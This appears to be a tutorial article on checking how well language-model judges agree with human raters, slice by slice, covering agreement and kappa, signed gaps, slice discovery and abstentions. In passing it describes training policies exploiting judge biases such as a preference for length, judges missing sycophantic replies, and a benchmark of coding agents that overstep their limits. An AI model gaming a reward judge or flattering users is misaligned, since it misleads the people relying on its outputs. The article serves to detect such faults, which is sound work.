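# Checking how well language-model judges agree with human raters, slice by slice

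## What a single agreement figure says and what it leaves out

A language-model judge is a language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, used to grade text. It receives a question, one or two answers (usually written by other language models) and instructions on what makes an answer good, and it returns a verdict. Researchers turned to judges because open-ended questions have no answer key. A short program cannot decide which of two travel blog posts is better, for example. People can, but they are slow and expensive. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid their raters $20 for every 20 questions.

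Judges work in two formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer scoring, it sees one answer and gives it a mark, say from 1 to 10, or a yes or no on some criterion. Zheng and colleagues noted that pairwise comparison scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and that single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that mark mathematics solutions, pairwise comparison is central to collecting preferences for training, and scoring matters more where the absolute mark counts, as in grading against a rubric.

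### What judges are for

Benchmark builders use language-model judges to rank models when there are more answers than people could read. For *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 170,520 model answers to riddles from 62 communities. Native speakers' labels covered about 59% of the answers, and fixed rules and two judges scored most of the rest.

Developers also use judges to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that scored well. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists judges as one of three sources of that score, beside reward models that learn from preference data and rules that check an answer mechanically. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method for open-ended questions, which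 uses no human labels in the training loop. Each question has a list of weighted criteria. The judge marks each criterion true or false for an answer, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. An answer that meets criteria worth 3 and 2 but misses one worth 5 earns 0.5. The training algorithm then compares the rewards of several answers to the same question (eight in their experiments) and pushes the policy, meaning the model in training, towards the better-rewarded ones.

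So people have to check the judge beforehand. They ask human raters to score or compare the same items, and each rater's score or choice is a human label. Headline agreement is the share of all labelled items on which judge and human give the same verdict. This share is hard to interpret alone because people also disagree with each other, so validations compare it with a human baseline, which is how often two human raters agree on the same items. A judge passes if it agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, treats the reliability of its human graders as a ceiling for the judge.

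### The MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena validation

The claim that language-model judges match people goes back largely to Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-4. Since judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, the researchers ran each pair twice with the order swapped. They counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and recorded inconsistent verdicts as a tie.

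| MT-Bench, pairwise GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped, first turn | 85% (859 votes) | 81% (479) | 50% |
| Ties dropped, second turn | 85% (864) | 82% (474) | 50% |
| Ties counted, first turn | 66% (1,343) | 63% (721) | 33% |
| Ties counted, second turn | 66% (1,325) | 67% (707) | 33% |

The well-known result, that GPT-4 agrees with humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agree with each other, excludes ties. Excluding them removes about 36% of the first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and a human, and these are the close calls. With ties counted, agreement falls to 66%, partly because chance agreement is lower too, and on the second turn two humans agree slightly more often than GPT-4 and a human do. The pattern is similar for 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and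 vote for the better reply. Agreement there is 87% without ties and 64% with them. Chatbot Arena has no human baseline, because only the user who held a conversation votes on it.

The human baseline can come out low because of how it is calculated, as Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the human baseline on that question is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so a judge can beat the baseline simply by siding with majorities. To correct for this, the researchers also measured how often a single human agrees with the majority of humans, which sets an upper bound for any judge. Without ties, this was 90% on the first turn and 91% on the second. GPT-4's 85% is five or six points below that bound, although it does not fall short of the plain human baseline.

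Human labels also contain mistakes. When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

This evidence about judges is out of date, since far stronger models have long replaced GPT-4, but researchers still use the same form of argument. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a chatbot's reply breaks one of nine design requirements, for example by flattering the user or by failing to disclose that it is an AI. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, gives a yes or no on each requirement. To validate it, the researchers had six annotators label 90 replies, with two annotators per reply. Judge and human agreed 86.7% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level)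 of 0.71. Two humans agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. The researchers concluded that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other, which is true for those 90 replies taken together.

### The headline as a weighted average

A slice is a subset of the items defined by a feature of the prompt, the answers or the models that wrote them. Coding questions form a slice, and so do pairs in which one answer is twice as long as the other. Divide a test set into slices that do not overlap and that together cover every item. Write w for a slice's share of the items and a for the agreement within it. Then

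headline agreement = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

and a slice with a small share can do almost anything without moving the total.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answer pairs with no ties, a judge agrees with the human label on 798 of 950 pairs (84%). In each of the other 50 pairs, one answer declines the request, and the judge agrees with the human label on only 15 of them (30%). Overall agreement is 813 out of 1,000, or 81.3%, so the judge passes if the human baseline is 81%. Even if it disagreed with the human label on all 50 of these pairs, overall agreement would be 79.8%, still close to the baseline.

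The weak slice lowers overall agreement by 2.7 points, from 84% to 81.3%. For comparison, an agreement figure of 85% from 859 votes, as in MT-Bench, has a sampling margin of about 2.4 points either way, and a wider one if votes on the same question are correlated. A reader who saw only the total would have little reason to suspect a weak slice.

The formula also means that headline agreement depends on the mix of items as well as the judge. If the share of refusals in the example rose from 5% to 20%, the same judge's agreement would be 73.2%. Training alone can cause such a shift, because a policy rewarded for one kind of answer produces more of it.

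In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and humans depended on which two models had written the answers, ranging from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Many of the pairs were easy to judge because the six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, an early model with no training as an assistant. Overall agreement would have been nearer to 70% on a test set of closely matched models, which are what most developers now need to compare. The researchers also acknowledged that their study concerned helpfulness and largely neglected safety, so it provides little evidence that a judge handles refusals well.

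Huang and colleagues ran a second study to measure each of the nine requirements separately, with 20 new replies for each. Pooled agreement was 82.2% between judge and human and 86.7% between humans. Because every requirement had the same number of replies, the 82.2% is the plain average of nine figures, which vary widely. On whether a reply invents personal details about the chatbot, the judge agreed with humans 97.5% of the time and humans agreed with each other 95% of the time. On flattery, the figures were 70% and 90%. The samples are small (the flattery figures represent 28 of 40 comparisons and 18 of 20), but two judges from other companies agreed with humans even less often on the same flattery items, at 65% each, so a quirk of one model is an unlikely explanation.

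A low agreement figure on a slice can also mean that the judge often failed to distinguish the answers, which is a milder fault than preferring the one people rejected. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes a judge setup that passed an aggregate test on 485 tasks but matched the reference preference in only 38% of calls on one subset, precise instruction following. Of those 154 calls, 58 matched the reference, 91 were neutral and 5 went against it. The judge in the worked example was allowed no ties, so its 30% agreement means that it picked the answer people rejected in the other 70% of cases.

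A higher overall figure also does not guarantee a better result in training. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that answer true or false with judges that rate each criterion from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the judge, ratings lowered accuracy in all four settings, yet the policies trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because finer scores produce fewer ties between answers and so give the policy more to learn from. The test was limited because the policies were small and the reference labels came from a vote of three stronger models, not from human raters. Still, it suggests that someone who picks a training judge by overall accuracy alone may pick the wrong one.

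### Scattered and one-sided disagreement

An agreement figure shows how often a judge and a human disagree, but not in which direction. Suppose they compare 100 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer, and disagree on 30. The human prefers the longer answer in 50 pairs. In the first case, the judge switches to the longer answer 15 times and to the shorter answer 15 times, so it also prefers the longer answer in 50 pairs. In the second case, all 30 disagreements favour the longer answer, so the judge prefers it in 80. Agreement is 70% in both cases, but the signed gap distinguishes them. This is how often the judge favours answers with a given feature, minus how often humans do, and it is zero in the first case and 30 points in the second. A policy scored by the judge can gain a good deal by writing longer answers in the second case, but nothing in the first.

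Scattered disagreement often comes from the items being rated. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with human coders who sort texts into categories, and found that model-human agreement falls sharply on texts the human coders disagree about. Much of that disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or unclear coding rules, so a better judge would not remove it.

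A high overall agreement figure can hide errors that all go in the same direction. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the judge matched the human consensus on 70 of 73 replies, which is 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.78. All three errors were sycophantic replies that the judge missed, out of only nine that humans had marked as sycophantic. Nine cases are too few to estimate the miss rate reliably, but missed sycophancy is the error that a developer training against it should worry about.

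How much a one-sided error matters depends on what the judge is used for. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) traced most of its judge's shortfall to two kinds of excessive strictness: the judge marked as errors all mismatches in entry type and all citations that gave the preprint's identifier instead of the published article's. Replacing the judge's labels with human ones changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Rankings are even less sensitive to such errors. When Huang and colleagues re-scored their models with GPT-5.4, it found 2 to 13 points more violations than Claude Opus 4.6 for every model, yet the two rankings were nearly the same (rank correlation 0.975). Strictness that affects all models about equally does not change their order. In training, however, the error does not cancel out if it correlates with a feature that the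 policy can add to its answers.

When a judge and human raters choose between two answers with no ties, agreement well below 50% on a slice with enough labels means the judge tends to choose against the raters. If two raters from the same pool each choose the first answer with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half. A judge that guesses at random also agrees with people half the time. Neither ambiguity nor guessing can therefore explain a figure like 30%. Above 50%, the figure alone doesn't show the direction of the disagreements, so someone has to count how many go each way.

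The analyst first chooses the slices and labels every item by slice, then decides what to measure in each and collects enough human labels to tell a real gap from noise. The analyst then measures the gaps by task and topic, length, refusal and model family, works out which ones a policy would exploit in training, and corrects or replaces the judge on those slices.

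## Choosing the slices and labelling the items

The table below lists common slicing features of the prompt, the answers and the source (the models that wrote the answers). Every item needs a label for every feature, and some labels are much easier to get right than others.

| Group | Feature | Usual origin of the label | Common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Task type | The test set's own categories, or a model that reads the prompt | Prompts that ask for two things, such as code and an explanation |
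| Prompt | Topic | Website tags, or a model | Overlapping topics, and rare topics that the labeller misses |
| Prompt | Language | Language-detection software | Short or mixed-language prompts |
| Prompt | Difficulty | The benchmark's own levels, or the failure rate of a few reference models | Levels that come from the votes under study |
| Answers | Length difference | A count of words, characters or tokens | Code, tables, and languages without spaces between words |
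| Answers | Formatting | A count of headings, bullets, bold text or line breaks | Raters who saw a different rendering from the judge |
| Answers | Refusal | A phrase search or a classifier | Polite or partial refusals |
| Source | Model family | A log of which model wrote each answer | Models that one developer built on another's weights |

Analysts tend to slice by whatever is easy to compute. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, reviewed the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing model evaluations. Text domain was a slicing criterion 65 times and text length 61 times, but topic only 3 times. Almost all the criteria came from existing annotations or a few lines of code. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for comparing language models, is motivated by the fact that slicing by metadata only helps if someone has already recorded the right categories.

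Keyword search is a poor way to find the items in a slice. In a small set of hotel reviews, Yang and colleagues found that searching for the word "location" picked out only 6% of the reviews about location. A longer list of search terms, which they wrote after reading 30% of those reviews, still found only 65%. Asking a language model a yes-or-no question about each text worked better, but accuracy depended heavily on how common the slice was. For book reviews, which made up 61% of one dataset, the F1 score (which combines missed items and false alarms, with 100% as perfect) was about 96%. For eight demographic groups in a set of online comments, each under 3% of the data, the best setup averaged 59%. The labelling model was small and is now well out of date. A stronger one makes fewer mistakes, but rare slices remain harder, because even a low rate of false alarms on the other 99% of items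 can produce more false alarms than there are real items in a 1% slice.

Length and formatting can be measured just by counting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters to measure length and line breaks to measure paragraphs. Qualities such as creativity or clarity need a model to score them. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined simple counts with model scores to get 47 answer features. Many measured nearly the same thing, so the team merged the correlated ones, which cut the number of features by about 30% on one benchmark and 20% on another.

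Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges compare 50,013 answer pairs on 87 attributes, each in both answer orders. They then built a profile of each judge by fitting a weight per attribute to predict its overall verdicts from its attribute verdicts. Gemma-4-31B gives more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B gives more to empathy than to correctness. Profiles from two halves of the data nearly coincide for the same judge (reliability 0.91 to 0.99), but the average correlation between different judges' profiles is only 0.61.

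The same data suggest which attributes a model can label reliably. Among 19 judges (the other two had severe position bias), two judges that chose different winners still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of an attribute. For all 21 judges, this figure was 91.5% on harmfulness but only 66.0% on the correctness of the final answer and 64.2% on factual accuracy, where chance would give 50%. If a question has a definite answer, judges that disagree on it cannot all be right, so a slice that depends on which answer is factually better needs an answer key or an expert. Even high agreement, as on harmfulness, does not prove that the labels are right.

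Source labels are exact if someone logged which model produced each item. They matter even when the judge is unrelated to the models it grades, because reward models can favour the styles of particular models, as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another*. But model families also differ in the quality and typical length of their outputs, so slicing by source partly slices by quality and length too.

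### Length, bins and pairs

The lengths of two answers can be compared as a difference, a ratio or a standardized score. A difference of 100 words is obvious between answers of 50 and 150 words but easy to miss between answers of 850 and 950. A ratio distinguishes these cases (3 against about 1.1), but it exaggerates trivial gaps: "Yes, it is" is three times as long as "Yes". A standardized score takes the difference, subtracts the average difference and divides by the standard deviation across the test set. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses this form in a regression, where it puts length on the same scale as other features. However, one standard deviation might be 60 words in one test set and 300 in another. For slices that people will read in a table, a ratio with a minimum difference in words is usually the clearest.

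Bins can have fixed edges or quantile edges. A fixed bin, such as "at least twice as long", means the same thing in every test set but may be almost empty in some. Quantile bins hold equal numbers of items, but their edges depend on the data. If a policy's answers get longer during training and the analyst recomputes the quantiles at each check, "the longest fifth" will cover longer and longer answers. It is better to set the edges once and keep them. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026), a study of how to check suspected error patterns, does this by splitting each numeric feature at its median in the first batch of data, without looking at the errors, and applying the same cut to later data.

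In single-answer scoring, an answer is labelled as either a refusal or not. In pairwise comparison, the label has to describe the pair, so it has three possible values: neither answer is a refusal, one is, or both are. Only pairs with exactly one refusal can show whether the judge favours refusals more than people do. Movva and colleagues make the general point that a dataset can measure a preference for a feature only if the two answers differ on that feature. They found that answers in PRISM, which come from 21 models, differ mostly in style, tone and refusal. Answers in Community Alignment, where a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, differ mostly in content. This variation is worth checking before paying for any human labels.

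### Combinations run out of data

A judge may do well on code and on long answers but badly on long answers that contain code. Only a combined slice would show this, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Eight task types, five length bins and three refusal states make 8 × 5 × 3 = 120 cells. With 3,000 labelled pairs, the average cell holds 25. The cells of most interest hold far fewer. If exactly one answer refuses in 5% of pairs, those 150 pairs are spread over 40 cells, an average of fewer than four each.

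A practical compromise is to report each feature on its own and add only the combinations that the analyst had a reason to suspect beforehand. Another option is a regression such as the model of Maia Polo and colleagues, which uses all the data at once to estimate one coefficient per feature for the gap between judge and human. The three features above would need 13 coefficients and an intercept instead of 120 separate figures. The regression assumes that the effects add up, so it will miss a weakness that appears only in one combination unless the analyst includes a term for it.

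### Define slices by what is known before the vote

A slice should depend only on what the analyst knows before any human or judge votes. The analyst can test this by deleting the verdict columns and checking whether every item can still be assigned to its slice. If not, the selection itself will push agreement up or down. For example, Cao and colleagues formed a subset of 11,524 pairs on which at least a third of the judges with a definite verdict chose the less popular answer. Agreement between judges is 49.8% on this subset, against 74.0% on the full set, and Cao and colleagues note that the selection produced the low figure. They used the subset to study attributes, which is legitimate, but it would be a mistake to report it as a type of question on which judges do badly.

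Analysts are most likely to break the rule when they slice by difficulty, because disagreement among raters is a convenient measure of it. To use this measure, they need a separate group of raters whose votes are not also the reference. Slicing by which answer people preferred also breaks the rule, and does the most damage in analyses of length.

### How label errors shrink a real gap

When an automatic labeller puts items in the wrong slice, it mixes the two groups and makes them look more alike. Let a be the true agreement inside the slice and b the true agreement outside it. Let p be the share of flagged items that really belong to the slice, and m the share of unflagged items that really belong to it. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the judge's errors, agreement is pa + (1 − p)b on the flagged items and ma + (1 − m)b on the rest. Subtracting gives

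measured gap = (p − m) × true gap

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the judge agrees with people on 30% of the 50 refusal pairs and 84% of the other 950. Suppose a classifier finds 40 of the 50 refusal pairs and wrongly flags 40 others. It labels 95% of all pairs correctly, but only half the pairs it flags are real refusals, so measured agreement is 57% on the flagged pairs and 83.4% on the rest. The gap shrinks from 54 points to 26. A more serious problem is that a reader could attribute the 57% to ambiguous items, which could not explain the true figure of 30%.

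On a rare slice, false alarms do far more harm than misses. If the classifier found only 25 of the 50 refusal pairs but flagged nothing else, the expected gap would still be almost 53 points, though with half the data. The easiest fix is for a person to read every flagged item, here 80 pairs. If that is too many, the analyst can check a random sample of flagged and unflagged items by hand, estimate p and m, and divide the measured gap by p − m.

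This correction fails if the labeller and the judge make the same mistakes. A judge that does not recognise a polite, partial refusal may well score it wrongly, and a classifier that runs on the same model may leave those cases out of the slice.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much errors in model-made labels affect social science findings. They used 18 models to redo 37 labelling tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best of these models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Both missed effects and false ones occurred, but missed effects were more common, as dilution would predict.

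### Slices fixed in advance and slices found by search

Slices that an analyst fixes in advance are easy to interpret and hard to tailor to the result. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large evaluation of judges, shows the benefit of deciding in advance. The study recorded seven hypotheses before collecting data on the newest models, including that kappa would differ by no more than 5 points across judges. Kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898, and the study reported that the prediction had failed. However, fixed slices cover only weaknesses somebody has thought of.

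Automatic slice discovery searches for the others. Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, is among the easiest methods to follow. It was built to debug classifiers but works with any error score. Applied to a judge, it would run like this:

1. Give each item a loss of 1 if judge and human disagree and 0 if they agree.
2. Divide numeric features into bins. For features with very many values, keep the most frequent and put the rest under "other".
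3. For every slice with a single feature value, compare the average loss inside (L₁) with the average loss on all other items (L₀). The effect size is √2 × (L₁ − L₀) / √(v₁ + v₀), where v₁ and v₀ are the variances of the losses.
4. Take the slices whose effect size exceeds a chosen threshold, largest slice first, and test each for statistical significance. Report those that pass.
5. Extend each remaining slice by one more feature value, skip any combination that lies inside a slice already reported, and return to step 3.
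6. Stop after a set number of slices, or when no combinations remain.

In the refusal example, the losses are 0.70 and 0.16 and the effect size is 1.3, which is very large by the usual rule of thumb. The search would report refusals in its first round. Because it starts with single features, the slices it reports tend to have short descriptions that a person can understand. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) uses linear algebra to search the same kind of space faster. By default, the Python package Sliceline allows slices that combine four features and contain as few as ten items, which is far too few for a reliable agreement figure.

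These searches need a table of features, but *Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), works on raw data. It turns each item into a vector so that similar items lie close together, looks for clusters with many errors, and generates a description of each cluster. It found 36% of 1,235 known weak slices in images and medical signals, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It still missed most of them, so a search that finds no weak slices is only weak evidence that none exist.

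Movva and colleagues adapted the idea to pairs of answers. They take the difference between the two answers' vectors and train a small network to express it through 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model describes each feature after seeing five strong examples, and the researchers keep the description only if it predicts the feature on held-out pairs. A regression estimates how each feature affects human votes, with length held constant. An analyst could fit the same regression to the judge's votes and compare the coefficients. The vectors are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so the researchers leave out mathematics and coding questions.

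Other methods start from the disagreements. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) gives a language model the cases where human and model scores differ most and has it maintain a list of features that might explain the differences. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which tests reward models, is stricter. It keeps a suspected bias only if the reward model disagrees with a clear human preference and altering the answers shifts the score as predicted.

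All these methods pick the largest gaps out of many, and the largest gaps are partly due to chance. The three features in the 120-cell example define 215 slices, counting single features, pairs and triples. If the judge were equally good on all of them, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 11. Repantis and colleagues saw this effect in a model's errors on 115 questions about long documents. Of 34 candidate features, 20 showed a gap of at least 10 points in the first part of the data, but only three of those did so again in the same direction on held-out questions. The gap for the one feature that had passed a screen against chance shrank from 36 points to 5.

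The analyst should search one part of the labelled items, freeze the definition of any slice that turns up, and measure that slice again on the held-out part. All pairs that share a prompt belong on the same side of the split. A slice that fails this check may still have a real problem, because small samples often miss one. With the sample sizes they had, Repantis and colleagues would have confirmed a true 15-point gap less than 10% of the time. Several confirmed slices can also reflect a single fault. In a test with a planted weakness, five of the six patterns they confirmed were versions of the same one. When the held-out part is too small, the analyst can use the frozen definition to pick new, unlabelled pairs from inside and outside the slice and pay raters to label only those.

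## Choosing what to measure within a slice

The analyst compares the judge's verdicts with the human labels inside each slice. When a verdict has only two possible values, four counts contain all the information. Suppose each pair has a longer and a shorter answer. Let B be the number of pairs where both judge and human choose the longer answer, J the number where only the judge does, H the number where only the human does, N the number where neither does, and T the total. The same counts work for single answers, with "gives a pass" in place of "chooses the longer answer".

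| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | (B + N) / T | How often does the judge give the human's verdict? |
| Kappa | (agreement − e) / (1 − e) | How far does agreement exceed what chance would produce? |
| Signed gap | (J − H) / T | Does the judge favour the feature more often than people do? |

Here e is the agreement expected by chance. It equals the judge's share of "longer" verdicts times the human's, plus the judge's share of "shorter" verdicts times the human's.

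### Direction

In the earlier example of 100 pairs, people prefer the longer answer in 50 pairs, and the judge disagrees with them on 30. The full counts show that kappa, like agreement, does not capture the direction of the errors.

| | Errors both ways | Errors all towards long |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer long (B) | 35 | 50 |
| Only the judge prefers long (J) | 15 | 30 |
| Only the human prefers long (H) | 15 | 0 |
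| Both prefer short (N) | 35 | 20 |
| Agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Phi (correlation) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Signed gap | 0 | 30 points |

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) explain in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that agreement, kappa, phi and F1 all stay the same if the judge's verdicts (J) and the human verdicts (H) swap places, so none of them can distinguish a lenient judge from a strict one. Phi is even higher for the one-sided judge, because it doesn't penalise a judge for saying "longer" more often than people do. On two-valued verdicts, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations and the Matthews coefficient all equal phi, so a validation that lists several of them reports the same number several times.

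One judge can be more lenient than another even when their error rates are similar. For *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of user memory, a linguist reviewed the cases where either of two judges contradicted the human label. The errors analysed made up 5.0% of the 1,543 questions for one judge and 6.2% for the other, but one of the two more often overrated wrong answers.

The signed gap can't be larger than the disagreement rate, so a slice with 95% agreement has a gap of at most 5 points. But a nonzero gap does not always mean that the judge favours one side, because random errors also pull the judge's share towards one half. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 90 of 100 pairs, and the judge gets a random 10% of verdicts wrong. It wrongly picks the shorter answer in 9 pairs and the longer answer in 1, so the signed gap is −8 points even though the judge has no preference about length.

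Two error rates show whether the judge's errors lean toward longer or shorter answers. The first, J / (J + N), is how often the judge prefers the longer answer when people prefer the shorter. The second, H / (B + H), is how often it prefers the shorter answer when people prefer the longer. Both are 10% in this example, as they should be for random errors. For the one-sided judge in the table, they are 60% and 0%.

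These formulas also assume that raters labelled a random sample of the slice. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images that a judge had already scored. The sample had equal numbers of images at each judge score, so the researchers had to weight each image by the inverse of its chance of selection. Without the weights, the estimated bias for one group of images would have been off by more than 0.38, when the raters' average marks ranged from 0.82 to 1.26.

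### Kappa when one verdict dominates

Suppose a judge and a human check 100 answers for a rare fault. Both pass 90 of them, and each fails 5 that the other passes, so they never fail the same one. They agree on 90% of the answers. Since each passes 95% of the answers, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, found it with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge. Kappa was 0.85 on a criterion about reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that agents rarely commit. The paradox also occurs among human raters. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, raters were unanimous on 84% of the items in one language, but their kappa was only 0.25. Three coders in *Observational Equivalence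 of LLM and Human Annotation* agreed on 90% of texts in one task and 88% in another, but their Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, for several raters) was 0.37 in the first task and 0.73 in the second. Fewer than 14% of the labels in the first task were positive.

Some researchers therefore drop kappa on lopsided data. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which stay high when one label dominates. For the 100 answers above, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89. These values are misleading for checking the judge, which caught none of the five answers that the human failed. Kappa, which is near zero, is the better summary here, but it depends on very few items. If two of the judge's five fails had matched the human's, kappa would have been 0.37. The safest course is to print the counts ("found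 0 of 5") next to any coefficient.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. Six judges assessed replies to 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Pairs of judges agreed on whether a reply was safe 73.8% of the time, yet alpha was −0.04. They agreed on whether it was a refusal 99.8% of the time, with an alpha of 0.40. For 56 requests about violence, crime and similar harms, they agreed on safety 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. The study had no human labels, so it shows how far the judges agree with each other but not which of them was right.

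Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute the high overlap and low alpha to label imbalance, but the judges also applied different standards to the safety question. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it, while the other judges mostly called it safe. If five judges always said "safe" and one always said "unsafe", 10 of the 15 pairs of judges would match (67%) and alpha would be −0.2. A negative alpha can therefore result from consistent disagreement between judges as well as from a shortage of positive cases.

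### Kappa does not average across slices

Unlike overall agreement, overall kappa is not a weighted average of its values in each slice, so it can be high even if kappa is zero in every slice. Suppose the judge and the human each pass 90% of the answers in an easy slice and 10% in a hard one, and their verdicts within each slice are unrelated. Agreement is 82% and kappa is 0 in both slices. If the slices are the same size, pooling them leaves agreement at 82% but lowers chance agreement to 50%, so kappa rises to 0.64. The pooled kappa is above zero only because the judge and the human both pass more answers in the easy slice.

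Rao and Callison-Burch give a milder example, in which the judge has a kappa of 0.9 on a common criterion and 0.2 on a rare one. The plain average of the two is 0.55, but the pooled kappa is about 0.85 because the common criterion has much more weight. Anyone who reports a single kappa should say how they combined the slices.

### Ties, abstentions and invalid verdicts

Besides declaring a tie, a judge may abstain by replying that it can't assess the answer, or return an invalid verdict, meaning output that the scoring program can't read. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on language-model judges and evaluators and found that researchers sometimes drop such cases and sometimes count them under another label, but almost never report this as a deliberate choice.

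The choice changes the result. In their worked example, judge and human mark the same 100 items, and each abstains on 20.

| Treatment of abstentions | Items used | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item if either abstained | 70 | 71.4% | 0.42 |
| Count an abstention as a fail | 100 | 70.0% | 0.39 |
| Keep abstention as a third verdict | 100 | 60.0% | 0.37 |

Dropping items on which the judge or the human abstained leaves only those that both decided, which are probably easier than the rest. Counting abstentions as fails treats "I can't tell" and "this is wrong" as the same verdict. Keeping abstentions as a third category is usually best if abstaining is a legitimate answer, but the analyst then has to decide whether a disagreement between "pass" and "can't tell" is as bad as one between "pass" and "fail".

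Each slice needs its own abstention rate. A judge that abstains on 2% of a whole test set might abstain on 40% of a slice that makes up 5% of it, and agreement on the remaining 60% would be weak evidence about the slice as a whole. The rate also depends on the prompt. According to *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, a prompt that aggressively discounts presentation can make a judge abstain much more often. If an analyst compares two prompts and drops the abstentions, each prompt is tested on a different set of pairs.

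A simple way to handle ties when calculating the signed gap is to count each tie as half a vote for each answer, which keeps every pair in the calculation. How ties are handled has an especially large effect on how often refusals appear to win.

Invalid (unreadable) verdicts usually matter less, but they are worth checking. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared counting them as positive, counting them as negative and dropping them. The choice changed the sum of a judge's false positive and false negative rates by up to 0.061. An effect of that size could create or erase a 5-point gap, though it would not hide the 54-point gap on refusals in the earlier example.

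### A human baseline for each slice

Human agreement varies widely between slices, so each slice needs its own baseline. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, coders labeled 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks. On average, two coders agreed on 99% of texts when looking for negative campaigning, but on only 53% when looking for emotive rhetoric.

Human agreement varies similarly across communities in the riddle benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues. Overall, two native speakers agreed on whether an answer was correct with a kappa of 0.80, and the judges matched them at 0.79 to 0.81, but human kappa ranged from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda. A judge with a kappa of 0.75 in both communities would do better than a second human on the Ukrainian riddles and clearly worse on the Luganda ones. Measured against the overall baseline, it would look slightly weak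 on both.

Agreement between raters is a fair baseline only if they had the same items, instructions and response options as the judge. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), two graduate students independently labeled 40 samples per task, using the same codebooks as the models. If raters discuss hard cases before rating, they share information that the judge lacks, which raises their agreement.

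With more than two raters, it helps to show the spread of agreement between pairs of raters as well as the average. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five expert raters, which gives ten pairs and so ten values of kappa. The researchers compare the judge's kappa, with its confidence interval, to the range of those ten values and don't interpret small differences.

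### The baseline is not the ceiling

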